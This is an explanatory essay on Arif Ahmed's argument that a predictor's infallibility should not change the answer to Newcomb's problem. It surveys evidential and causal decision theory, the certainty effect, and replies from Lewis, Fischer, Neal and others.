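# Arif Ahmed's "Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem" and the case against two-boxing

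## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does it mean for the predictor to be infallible?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The American physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. It became famous because two principles that look equally sound lead to opposite choices. The first is to pick the act with the highest expected payoff, and the second is to pick an act that does better however things stand.

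In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a very reliable but imperfect predictor has predicted your choice. Many people feel that what you should do changes if you are certain her prediction is correct. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that it is irrational to think so, and that the feeling comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. He is comparing the two versions, and the comparison alone does not settle what you should choose in either.

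### The boxes and the payoffs

You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep the contents. A predictor has already predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw one-boxing and left it empty if she foresaw two-boxing. You know all this, and you know that her record is excellent. Nozick, in comments printed in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of human psychology. To close a loophole, he also stipulated that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that you will leave the choice to a random event.

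| | She foresaw one-boxing | She foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Readers of *Scientific American* wrote letters trying to resolve the paradox. Among the first 148, 89 favoured taking one box, 37 favoured taking both, and most of the rest thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers favour two boxes by a small margin. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31.2% toward one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

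### Dominance

The case for two-boxing comes from reading the table one column at a time. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing does better by $1,000 in each column, so it is said to *dominate* one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would leave you better off. She will tell you to take both boxes whether she saw a million or nothing, so you can know her advice without receiving it.

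Dominance reasoning can go wrong, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her mistake is that studying changes her chance of passing. The principle must therefore be restricted to say that an act is better if it does better in every state of the world, provided that the choice of act does not affect which state obtains. Newcomb's problem meets that condition because the predictor has already acted, and nothing you do now will put money into the box or take it out.

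One could restrict dominance further, to cases where your act also gives you no *evidence* about which state obtains. Dominance would then not apply to Newcomb's problem, since choosing one box is excellent evidence that the million is inside. Nozick rejected this restriction because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene for it also makes people tend toward the scholarly life. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he has the disease. But he reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that S was his father, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's career is evidence about who his father is, but it has no effect on who his father is.

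Nozick cautioned that a clear case does not settle a hard one that resembles it, because whatever makes the first clear might also be a reason to decide the two differently. Anyone who relies on the parallel between Newcomb's problem and the choice of career still has to explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much less clear.

Another way to divide the possibilities is into "she predicted correctly" and "she predicted incorrectly". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 if she is right and $1,001,000 if she is wrong, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Neither act dominates. But you can affect whether she is right. If the million is already in the box, you make her right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. So the restricted principle applies to the table of predictions above but not to this division.

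### What the two theories calculate

The dispute over the boxes has become one between two general theories of rational choice. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational act is the one that is the best evidence of a good outcome. According to causal decision theory (CDT), whose adherents are called causalists, it is the act that you expect to cause the best outcome. Both theories multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities.

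Write Cr(S) for your credence in a state S, meaning how strongly you believe that S obtains. Write Cr(S | A) for your credence in S on the supposition that you do A, and u(A & S) for the value to you of doing A in state S. The states are ones that your act does not causally affect. In the compact form that Gallow gives in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, EDT maximises

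V(A) = Σ Cr(Sᵢ | A) × u(A & Sᵢ)

and CDT maximises

U(A) = Σ Cr(Sᵢ) × u(A & Sᵢ).

The only difference is the "| A". EDT lets your act count as news about the state, and CDT does not. (The letters come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper set the two theories side by side. V measures how welcome the news of your act would be, and U measures how well the act serves your goals.)

Now put in the numbers. Assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to you, and that the predictor has the same accuracy p whichever choice you make. For EDT:

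V(one-boxing) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = p × 1,000,000

V(two-boxing) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The expected values of one-boxing and two-boxing are equal when 2p × 1,000,000 = 1,001,000, so p, the predictor's accuracy, is 0.5005. Above that figure EDT recommends taking one box. The threshold is barely above chance because the thousand is so small beside the million. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and thought it settled the problem. At 95% accuracy, the figure in Schwarz's worked example, one-boxing has an expected value of 950,000 and two-boxing 51,000. Gallow's predictor is only 60% accurate, and one-boxing still comes out ahead, by 600,000 to 401,000.

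Using a single p assumes that the predictor is as good at spotting one-boxers as two-boxers, and she might not be. Let a be your credence that the million is there if you one-box, and b your credence that it is there if you two-box. EDT then favours one-boxing exactly when a − b exceeds 0.001. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, constructs a lopsided version in which the predictor never misses a one-boxer, so a = 1. EDT then recommends one-boxing as long as b is below 0.999, which holds unless she mistakes almost every two-boxer for a one-boxer.

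For CDT, let q be your credence, before you choose, that the million is in the box:

U(one-boxing) = q × 1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever q is, and p does not appear in the calculation. Causalists don't expect to outwit the predictor, though. As Nozick had to point out to several correspondents, someone persuaded by dominance fully expects to find the opaque box empty and go home with $1,000, but still thinks that taking both boxes is the best thing to do.

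### The limit case

Everything so far concerns the *standard case*, in which the predictor is very reliable but might be wrong. In the *limit case* she is infallible, and p = 1. You then know that two of the four outcomes will not occur. You won't get $1,001,000, since that would mean taking both boxes after she had predicted one-boxing, and you won't get nothing, since that would mean taking one box after she had predicted two-boxing. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 if you take one box and $1,000 if you take both. Nozick, a two-boxer in the standard case, would take one box in the limit case.

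Certainty that the predictor was right rules out a whole column of the decision table if the columns are "she was right" and "she was wrong". If the columns are her possible predictions, it rules out only one cell in each, so both columns remain possible and you still don't know whether the million is in the box.

But what exactly are you certain of? At least three different claims go under the name of infallibility:

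- Her prediction is certainly correct, as a matter of fact.
- Her prediction could not have been wrong.
- Her prediction would have been right whatever you had chosen.

Ahmed uses "infallible" to mean only that the prediction is "certainly actually correct", that is, you are certain that it is in fact correct. Other writers use the word for something stronger. Fischer (2001), in *Critical Notice*, calls a predictor who is never actually wrong "inerrant" and keeps "infallible" for one who is *necessarily* correct. Ahmed's predictor would therefore be merely inerrant in Fischer's vocabulary, though Ahmed also makes you certain of her success. Readers can easily carry a conclusion about one of these predictors over to the other without noticing.

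A coin toss shows how much the claims differ. Yesterday Ann wrote "heads" on a slip of paper, purely as a guess about this morning's toss. The coin has now landed, and someone you trust completely has seen both the coin and the slip. He tells you that they match, but not which side came up. You can be certain that Ann guessed correctly. Yet she could have been wrong, because if the coin had landed tails, her slip would still have read "heads".

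The same thing can happen with the boxes. Suppose the predictor has no insight into you and made her prediction by tossing a coin. A visitor from tomorrow, whom you trust completely, tells you that the prediction matches the choice you are about to make, but not what either of them is. The predictor is now infallible in Ahmed's sense. She could still have been wrong, because the coin could have landed the other way. She would also have been wrong if you had chosen differently, because the coin had already landed. The story is contrived, but it requires only that your certainty can come from something other than the predictor's skill.

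The two stronger claims also differ from each other. Suppose a predictor reads your choice off a brain scan, using a scanner that happened to work perfectly this morning. If you had been going to choose differently, your brain would have been in a different state and she would have predicted differently. So she would have been right whatever you chose, but she could still have been wrong, because the scanner might have broken down.

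That description of the brain scan lets the past vary along with the choice. Philosophers call such a conditional *backtracking*, and ordinary speech allows it. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper that discusses Gibbard and Harper's argument, gives the example of a man known to be obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. If he had got up at six rather than eight, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. That sounds true, although getting up early does not cause an earlier bedtime the night before.

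Causalists instead read the conditionals that matter for choice by holding the past fixed and varying only the act. David Lewis distinguished the two readings in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) and said that only the ordinary, non-backtracking conditionals persuaded him. Suppose you take both boxes, as the predictor foresaw, and the opaque one is empty. On Lewis's reading, if you had taken only the opaque box, it would still have been empty and her prediction would have been wrong. So it is false that she would have been right whatever you chose, even if she has never made a mistake and never will. Gibbard and Harper accepted this consequence, and they too used "infallible" to describe a predictor who in fact always predicts correctly.

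The choice of reading can change which option causal decision theory recommends. The theory can be stated with conditionals, using your credence that *if you were to one-box, the million would be there*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the past is held fixed, this credence is your credence that the predictor predicted one-boxing. Two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead, as before. If backtracking is allowed, someone sure that the predictor would have been right either way would value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, as EDT does in the limit case. This is why, as Carlson (1998) notes in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, philosophers have often taken the right answer to depend on whether such backtracking is plausible.

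## Why does Ahmed say that infallibility should make no difference?

Some people would take one box if the predictor were infallible but both boxes if she were merely very good. Ahmed attacks this view, the *split answer*. It seems to be common, since Leslie (1991) remarks that many people would take both boxes given "the slightest chance" of a wrong prediction.

### The appeal of the split answer

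If the predictor is infallible, you can be certain that two of the four outcomes won't happen. The remaining two are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the choice seems obvious. The dominance argument for taking both boxes also seems to fail. It compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and $1,000 with nothing, and each comparison includes an amount that you know nobody will receive. If there is even a slim chance that the predictor is wrong, all four outcomes remain possible, and the dominance argument seems to hold.

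One of Gardner's correspondents, Robert Heppe, called Newcomb's problem "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". If the predictor filled the box after watching you choose, you would obviously take one box. The payoffs in the two problems match exactly if the predictor is infallible, but only roughly if she is fallible, because she can make a mistake that an onlooker wouldn't. Even with an infallible predictor, the order of events differs, and a causalist will reply that this difference is decisive.

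Nozick usually gets the credit for the split answer, but his 1969 wording supports a slightly different view. In a passage quoted in Craig (1987), *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, he discusses a predictor who looks into the future and so is "no more likely to be wrong about what you do" than a bystander watching you choose. In that case, he writes, "You take only what is in the second box." His advice here depends on how the predictor gets her answer. This kind of foresight doesn't require certainty, since a bystander can be mistaken. Certainty is also possible without foresight, because the visitor from tomorrow can make you certain about a predictor who merely tossed a coin.

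In a first-person passage in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the speaker distinguishes the cases in much the same way. The speaker would take both boxes if the predictor were a human relying on statistics, but would probably take only one if the predictor were a genie or a god, for fear that the choice might affect the prediction "through some sort of backward causation or timeless omniscience".

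That fear is a perfectly good reason to change your answer, even for a causalist. Let r be your credence that your choice controls the prediction, so that the million will be there if you take one box and not if you take both. Otherwise the contents are fixed whatever you do, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. One-boxing is then ahead by

r × 999,000 − (1 − r) × 1,000 = r × 1,000,000 − 1,000,

which is positive as soon as r exceeds 0.001. A suspicion of just over one in a thousand is enough. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, take a similar line without the formula. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, but they see reason to take one if they can't rule out an influence.

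Someone who hears "infallible" and pictures a god may therefore be reasonable to switch to one box, because the word has changed what they believe about causes. To test the split answer, you have to keep those beliefs fixed. The predictor acted yesterday, you are sure that nothing you do now affects what she did, and only the chance that she made a mistake changes, from tiny to zero.

### Is the split answer irrational?

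In the abstract of *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed doesn't give his premises for calling the split answer irrational. The argument below is a reconstruction, and his own may differ.

The table shows what the two main theories recommend as the predictor's accuracy rises. Schmidtz and Wright work out EDT's values at 90% accuracy, and Slate gives them at 99%. The other rows follow from the same formulas.

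| Accuracy | EDT's value for one-boxing | EDT's value for two-boxing | EDT's margin for one-boxing | CDT's margin for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 |
| 99.9999% | $999,999 | $1,001 | $998,998 | $1,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT, each extra percentage point of accuracy, including the last, adds $20,000 to the margin in favor of one-boxing, so going from 99.9999% to certainty adds $2. CDT's margin in favor of two-boxing doesn't change if you hold the past fixed. Neither theory changes its recommendation when the predictor becomes infallible.

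Accuracy can still matter. EDT's recommendation does change, but at 50.05%, far below the point where the split answer changes. Wolpert and Benford (2013) argue in *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* that the accuracy of the prediction is irrelevant, and that the conflict between one-boxing and two-boxing comes from two different assumptions about how your choice and the prediction are probabilistically related. That is a much stronger claim than Ahmed's, which concerns only the last step, from near-certainty to certainty.

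A defender of the split answer could reject both EDT and CDT, so the table alone doesn't show that she is wrong. But she still needs a reason for each half of her answer, and each reason counts against the other half. She presumably takes both boxes in the standard case because the contents are already fixed and she can't affect them, which is just as true in the limit case. She presumably takes one box in the limit case because she is sure that one-boxers get the million and two-boxers don't. But in the standard case she is *almost* sure of the same thing, and it would be odd for a reason worth nearly a million dollars to vanish because of a one-in-a-million doubt.

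She might answer that the reason doesn't disappear. Dominance outweighs it in the standard case but doesn't apply in the limit case, because half of the outcomes it compares are certain not to happen. The problem with this answer appears when you mix two kinds of predictor.

Suppose you don't know which of two predictors filled the box, and your choice has no bearing on which one it was. There is a 98% chance that it was an infallible predictor and a 2% chance that it was someone who simply tossed a coin. The prediction then has a 99% chance of being right (the whole of the 98%, plus half of the 2%), so this is a standard case, and the split answer is to take both boxes. Now look at the two possibilities separately. If it was the infallible predictor, the defender of the split answer herself thinks that one-boxing is better, by $999,000. If it was the coin-tosser, everyone thinks that two-boxing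 is better, by $1,000. Weighting each by its probability gives

0.98 × 999,000 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 979,000

in favour of one box, which is also EDT's margin at 99%. To take both boxes, she has to let a 2% chance of being $1,000 better off outweigh a 98% chance of being $999,000 worse off.

A committed causalist can escape this by denying the first figure, since she thinks two-boxing is $1,000 better whoever filled the box, even the infallible predictor. The defender of the split answer can't deny it, because it comes from her own verdict on the infallible predictor. She can instead refuse to combine the two comparisons, arguing that certainty gives her a reason only when she has it. She would then take both boxes while being 98% confident that, if she learned who had filled the box, she would think one-boxing better by almost a million dollars. That may not be a formal contradiction, but it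 is hard to see why anyone should choose that way.

Leslie describes a case that might suggest certainty differs in kind from near-certainty. He imagines a universe with two exactly mirrored halves, so that a double in the other half does whatever he does. He can't cause the double to throw a stone, but by throwing one himself he can "make it certain" that the double will. Leslie insists that this is more than giving himself evidence about the double. If one-boxing made the million certain in that sense, even a small risk of error would destroy the guarantee. But Ahmed's definition of infallibility requires only that you are certain the prediction is correct. The predictor who tossed a coin meets this definition, though nothing guarantees that her prediction will match your choice. Leslie's case may give a reason to one-box in some cases of perfect correlation, but it doesn't show that certainty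 alone makes the difference.

### The certainty effect

Ahmed also charges that the split answer comes from a cognitive illusion, which is meant to explain why people find it attractive if it is a mistake. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, had already applied the phrase to Newcomb's problem as a whole, but Ahmed applies it only to the apparent difference between two versions of the problem. He doesn't name the illusion in his abstract, but the works he cites suggest he means the *certainty effect*, people's tendency to give more weight to an increase in probability from near-certainty to certainty than to an equal increase elsewhere. These works include the 1953 paper in which the economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known example of the effect, and two later experimental papers.

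In the usual dollar version of Allais's example, you draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. You choose between A and B, and then, in a separate problem, between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| B | $0 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| C | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because a 10% chance of five million looks better than an 11% chance of one. But cover the last column and the two problems become identical. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they can't be a reason to prefer either option in a pair. In terms of expected utility, preferring A to B requires

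0.11 × u($1,000,000) > 0.10 × u($5,000,000) + 0.01 × u($0),

and preferring D to C requires exactly the reverse. No way of valuing the money makes both preferences come out right. Giving up one chance in a hundred of the million bothers people far more when they start from certainty than when they start from 11%.

Allais himself thought that this counted against the theory and not against the people. Someone might simply value security, and there is nothing illusory about that. A 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, makes this defence harder to sustain. They gave three groups of people different versions of a choice between $30 and a riskier $45:

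- Offered a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, 78% took the sure $30.
- Offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, only 42% went for the $30.
- The third group faced a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Anyone who got through would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose between these before the game began. Here 74% chose the $30.

The third group's real chances were 25% and 20%, the same as the second group's, yet people in it chose almost as though the $30 were guaranteed. They chose differently from the second group because the game was described differently. A taste for security can't explain the difference, because neither option guaranteed a win.

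People don't always overvalue certainty. In a 2008 paper that Ahmed also cites, Sharoni Shafir and colleagues had people and honeybees learn about rewards through repeated choices instead of from a description. The certainty effect appeared when the rewards were hard to tell apart, but it reversed when they were easy to tell apart, making the sure option less attractive. Tversky and Kahneman's result is still the closer model for Newcomb's problem, because people learn about that problem from a description.

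None of these experiments involved a predictor, so they show only that the certainty effect could explain the split answer. The effect can't turn a straightforward evidential reasoner into a two-boxer. Suppose someone reasons as EDT recommends but treats a 99% chance as though it were only 90%. She will still take one box, by a margin of $799,000, and would switch to two only if she treated 99% as roughly an even chance. The effect is a more plausible explanation for someone who is drawn to both arguments and close to undecided, since the thought of a *guaranteed* million might be enough to make her take one box.

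People may instead switch because infallibility makes them suspect that their choice affects the prediction. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling people exactly how the predictor works, ruling out any influence from their choice, and varying only her accuracy. If the share of one-boxers rose much more between 99% and 100% than between 98% and 99%, the certainty effect would be a good explanation. If that larger rise disappeared once people understood the mechanism, the split answer would look more like a reasonable response to an unclear story.

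### Two ways to be consistent

If the limit case and the standard case must have the same answer, there are two ways to give up the split answer. One can start from one-boxing in the limit case and infer one-boxing in the standard case, or start from two-boxing in the standard case and infer two-boxing in the limit case. Both inferences are valid and use the same premise.

The first is an argument against two-boxing, and it works best against someone who finds it obvious that you should take one box when the predictor is infallible. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, a LessWrong post, relies on a similar thought. It focuses on the limit case on the grounds that you can make the predictor as accurate as you like "without changing the nature of the problem".

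The second inference has supporters. Craig calls Lewis, Gibbard and Harper "invariant two-boxers" because they would take both boxes even if they knew they would get only $1,000. Ahmed's thesis gives them no reason to change their minds, since they never accepted the split answer. Ahmed draws neither inference in the paper's abstract. He defends EDT elsewhere, so the first inference is the natural one for him, but he needs more than the thesis about infallibility to establish it.

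Even if people exaggerate the difference between a certain million and a 99% chance of one, that doesn't show which judgment is wrong either. They may be undervaluing the 99% chance, so that the illusion makes two-boxing look right in the standard case. Or they may be overvaluing the guarantee, which would make one-boxing look right in the limit case only because of the illusion, and the argument against two-boxing would lose its starting point.

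## Can a causal decision theorist still take both boxes against an infallible predictor?

Yes, at least if "infallible" means only that the predictor is certain to be right. Ahmed's thesis requires only the same answer in the limit case and the standard case, and a causalist who takes both boxes in each already meets that requirement. There seems to be no published reply to *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, perhaps because committed causalists find little in it to object to. The nearest exchange is about other cases of Ahmed's, in which choices are predetermined. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson revised CDT to handle those cases, and Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the revised theory still recommends two boxes in every Newcomb problem. Possible causalist responses to the limit case itself have to come from work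 on other questions, much of it decades older than Ahmed's paper.

### Two-boxing for a certain thousand

Gibbard and Harper, as invariant two-boxers, would take both boxes even if they were certain of getting only $1,000, because with the past held fixed, taking only the opaque box would leave them with nothing.

Gibbard and Harper support this with a story much like Nozick's about the choice of career, which Craig summarises. King Solomon is tempted to commit adultery, but learns that it is a sign of lacking charisma, a purely genetic trait that protects kings from revolts. Gibbard and Harper think it would be irrational for him to abstain just to get good news about his genes. Even if the link between adultery and the gene had no exceptions, abstaining would not change his genes, so a causalist would have no reason to change the advice. Readers who feel less sure of the advice once the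 link is perfect are giving the split answer again, in a story with no predictor, and Ahmed's criticism of that answer would apply here too.

*Two-boxing is irrational* argues that the two-boxer in the limit case has no good account of what she is trying to achieve. The one-boxer's aim is to get a million. The two-boxer can't say that her aim is to get the most money, because she believes that she will get more if she one-boxes. She can say only that she wants more than she *would* get by taking one box. The paper accepts a comparative aim like this only if it leads to a non-comparative one. For example, someone obsessed with outdoing a business rival might believe that the rival would have made a million from a deal. He then aims to make more than a million, which gives him a reason to refuse an easy $900,000. The two-boxer's comparison leads only to the aim of getting more than nothing,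 and she can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she one-boxes.

A causalist will reject the rule that comparative aims must lead to plain ones. CDT's case for two-boxing is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so ruling out such comparisons comes close to assuming that CDT is false. The argument also applies to predictors who are only nearly infallible, so it does not support the split answer.

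### What is in your power?

Terence Horgan challenged how causalists read "what would happen". He argued that since you are virtually certain the predictor is right, you should ignore possibilities in which she is wrong. So he thought you should use the backtracking reading, on which the million would be there if you took one box.

His dispute with Lewis can be restated as a pair of arguments about what is in your power:

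- **For one box.** You can't make the predictor wrong. All you can do is get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both, so you should take one.
- **For both boxes.** You can't change what is in the opaque box. Whatever it holds, you can get $1,000 more by taking both.

"Can" can't mean the same thing in both of these arguments. If the contents are fixed and you are able to take either one box or two, you are able to make the predictor wrong, because one of your options would do it. Being certain that you *won't* do so doesn't make you *unable* to, as the case of the coin-tossing predictor shows. Jordan Howard Sobel seems to have made this point in *Infallible predictors* (1988). According to Weber's *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (2016), Sobel denied that the chooser could be sure in advance of being unable to falsify the prediction.

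Ellery Eells objected that Horgan's argument was circular. Horgan says you can be certain that the predictor is right independently of what you choose. If "independently" means that she would have been right either way, he has assumed the reading he set out to defend. Horgan replied that he meant something weaker, that your confidence in her doesn't rest on any belief about which choice you will make. That answers the charge of circularity but doesn't settle the dispute, because a two-boxer agrees about which outcomes will occur but denies that this determines what to compare them with.

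Horgan eventually called the debate a "hopeless stalemate". Craig thinks he conceded too much, and cites Horgan's own example of a Newcomb problem in which two-boxers end up dead. The example makes the downside of two-boxing vivid, but a causalist will ask whether the choice *causes* the death. If it does, causal decision theory rules out two-boxing, and otherwise the example is the original problem with higher stakes.

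### Is there a choice to make?

J. L. Mackie asked in 1977 how anyone could predict so well. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) quotes Mackie's conclusion that no "conceivable kind of situation" fits the problem's full intended description. One possible explanation is backward causation, where your choice affects the earlier prediction and so the contents of the box. Mackie accepted that one-boxing would then be justified, and any causalist can agree. Another is that your existing character determines what you will do. Mackie thought it "idle" in that case to ask what you should do, though he softened this for cases where character doesn't rigidly determine the choice and the predictor is less than perfect.

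If the agent has no choice, asking which boxes to take is pointless. That is an objection to the problem rather than to two-boxing, because nobody has then chosen well or badly. But being certain that the predictor is right doesn't imply that the agent has no choice. A prediction can be right or wrong whether or not the choice was determined, since a lucky guess can match an undetermined choice and a poor predictor can be wrong about a determined one.

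Sobel took a view like Mackie's in a 1998 book that Fischer reviews. He would take both boxes against a predictor who is never actually wrong, but he thought there was no decision to make if she *could not* be wrong. He compared this to knowing that one of two doors is sealed, but not which. You can wonder which door you will leave by and hope that it leads to the better prize, but you can't deliberate about which one to use.

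Fischer replies that you can *make* a choice without *having* one. Even if only one door will open, you can weigh the reasons for choosing each. He would take both boxes against Sobel's first predictor and one against the second, because he holds that you can perform only acts that are possible continuations of the actual past. If the predictor could have been wrong, both acts are possible whatever she predicted, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. If she couldn't have been wrong, only the act she predicted is possible, so there is nothing to compare it with and the dominance argument fails. Because you don't know which act that is, Fischer asks whether you would be better off in the world where you take one box or the world where you take two, and he takes one box.

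Sobel objected that, on Fischer's principles, whatever you do should count as rational, since it is the only thing you could have done. A causalist can also object to Fischer's last step. Only one of his two worlds is open to you, so asking which is better amounts to asking which would be better news, and that is the standard EDT uses. Fischer's position resembles the split answer, but Ahmed's criticism doesn't apply to it directly, because Fischer changes his answer when error becomes impossible, whereas Ahmed criticizes changing it when it becomes certain that no error will occur.

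### How the predictor gets it right

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, but that the answer depends on how the predictor works. Ahmed wrote in 2014 that the problem involves a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face, but Neal thinks a predictor could create a real case with today's technology. By examining people and relying on ordinary statistical patterns, the predictor could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Neal argues that the participants should still take both, because they would have plenty of time to think after the predictor had filled the boxes, and nothing they thought could change the contents.

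Near-perfect accuracy is different. Neal requires the predictor to be part of the physical world, which rules out seeing the future, and argues that such a predictor could be this accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If, as functionalists hold, a mind consists in the right pattern of processing, whatever carries it out, the simulation would be conscious too. Its experience would be just like the participant's, so when you find yourself choosing, you can't tell whether you are the participant or the simulation.

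If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, which matters to a causalist who cares about what the real participant receives. As with the suspicion that your choice controls the prediction, a credence of about one in a thousand that you are the simulation is enough to favour one box. If you think you are equally likely to be either, one-boxing has an expected payoff $499,500 higher. Neal adds that if simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several to improve her accuracy, you may do best to choose at random, although Nozick's rule that random choosers get an empty box would prevent this.

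Someone who thinks a simulation wouldn't be conscious can be sure of being the real participant, and should still take both boxes if CDT is right. Neal concedes that a simulated chooser may break the rules of Newcomb's problem. A simulated chooser's choice does affect the contents of the boxes, which the problem assumes it doesn't. So a causalist who switches to one box is responding to a possible influence on the contents, much like someone who suspects that the predictor is a god.

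None of this contradicts Ahmed. Neal's recommendation changes between moderate and near-perfect accuracy, whereas the split answer changes between near-perfect accuracy and certainty. A simulation that fails once in a million runs already gives a causalist reason to take one box, and removing that last failure adds no new reason. If the predictor tosses a coin and a visitor from tomorrow vouches for it, there is no simulation you could be, so Neal's argument gives you no reason to take one box.

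Weber reaches a similar result by treating the problem as a game. In his model, you have some credence that the predictor will see your choice and be able to refill the box afterwards. If you care only about expected money, you should take one box when that credence is at least 0.001, and both boxes when it is lower. The predictor knows your credence, so she can work out what you will do and is always right in both cases. Perfect accuracy is therefore compatible with either choice.

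### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers can reply that they end up richer. Against a fallible predictor this is true only on average, but against an infallible one every one-boxer ends up richer than every two-boxer. Without any exceptions to point to, two-boxers seem to have a hard time answering the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the box was already empty when they reached it. Ahmed calls this the *opportunity defence*. Infallibility helps the defence as much as it helps the objection. A few two-boxers find a million when the predictor is fallible, but none does when it is infallible, so all of them can say that they took all the money available.

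Gibbard and Harper concluded that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding the irrationality she foresees. Lewis concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept this. Suppose the predictor announces that she will instead reward whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. If one-boxing were irrational under EDT, she would leave the million for predicted one-boxers. One-boxing would then be excellent evidence of a million, which would make it rational under EDT after all. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is irrational under EDT. If the choices were tied, she would never leave a million, and the extra $1,000 would break the tie. So the new game is impossible. Followers of EDT can't knowingly face a problem in which the rational choice leaves them poorer in this way, and they can keep treating the two-boxers' poverty as a sign of error. Lewis called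 the result a standoff.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) gives a different reason to discount one-boxers' winnings. Followers of EDT do well in Newcomb problems, but Greene argues that their success doesn't generalise, so it can't vindicate the theory.

### Did two-boxers really have no chance?

Ahmed attacked the opportunity defence in 2019 with an argument from the free-will debate. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act even if he could not have done otherwise. In a *Frankfurt case*, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it if necessary. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones seems responsible for what he did, although Black's readiness to intervene left him no alternative.

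Ahmed starts from a case set in the 2008 US presidential election and changes it step by step into a Newcomb problem. Jones votes by pressing a button marked M for McCain or O for Obama. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern of activity. This pattern always appears about seven seconds before a decision to press M, though it can also appear when no such decision follows.

| Case | What Black does if the chip detects the pattern | What follows, according to Ahmed |
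|---|---|---|
| F1 | Makes Jones choose Obama | Jones has no opportunity to vote for McCain |
| F2 | Nothing, since he can only watch | Jones has an opportunity to vote for McCain |
| F3 | Resets the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama | Jones can press M, but can't record a vote for McCain |
| F4 | Resets the machine so that both buttons pay $1,000,000 | Jones can press M, but can't press M without getting the million |

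In F4 the machine pays out money instead of recording votes. Button O always pays $1,000, on top of anything Black adds, and M pays nothing unless Black has reset the machine. Pressing M is therefore one-boxing and pressing O is two-boxing. Everyone who presses M gets $1 million, as in the limit case. Jones presses O, the pattern never appears, and he gets $1,000.

Ahmed argues that Jones could have had the million. Jones had an opportunity to press M, but no opportunity to press M without getting the million, because Black had arranged things to prevent that. So he had an opportunity to press M and get the million, and he can't excuse his poverty by saying that he never had the chance.

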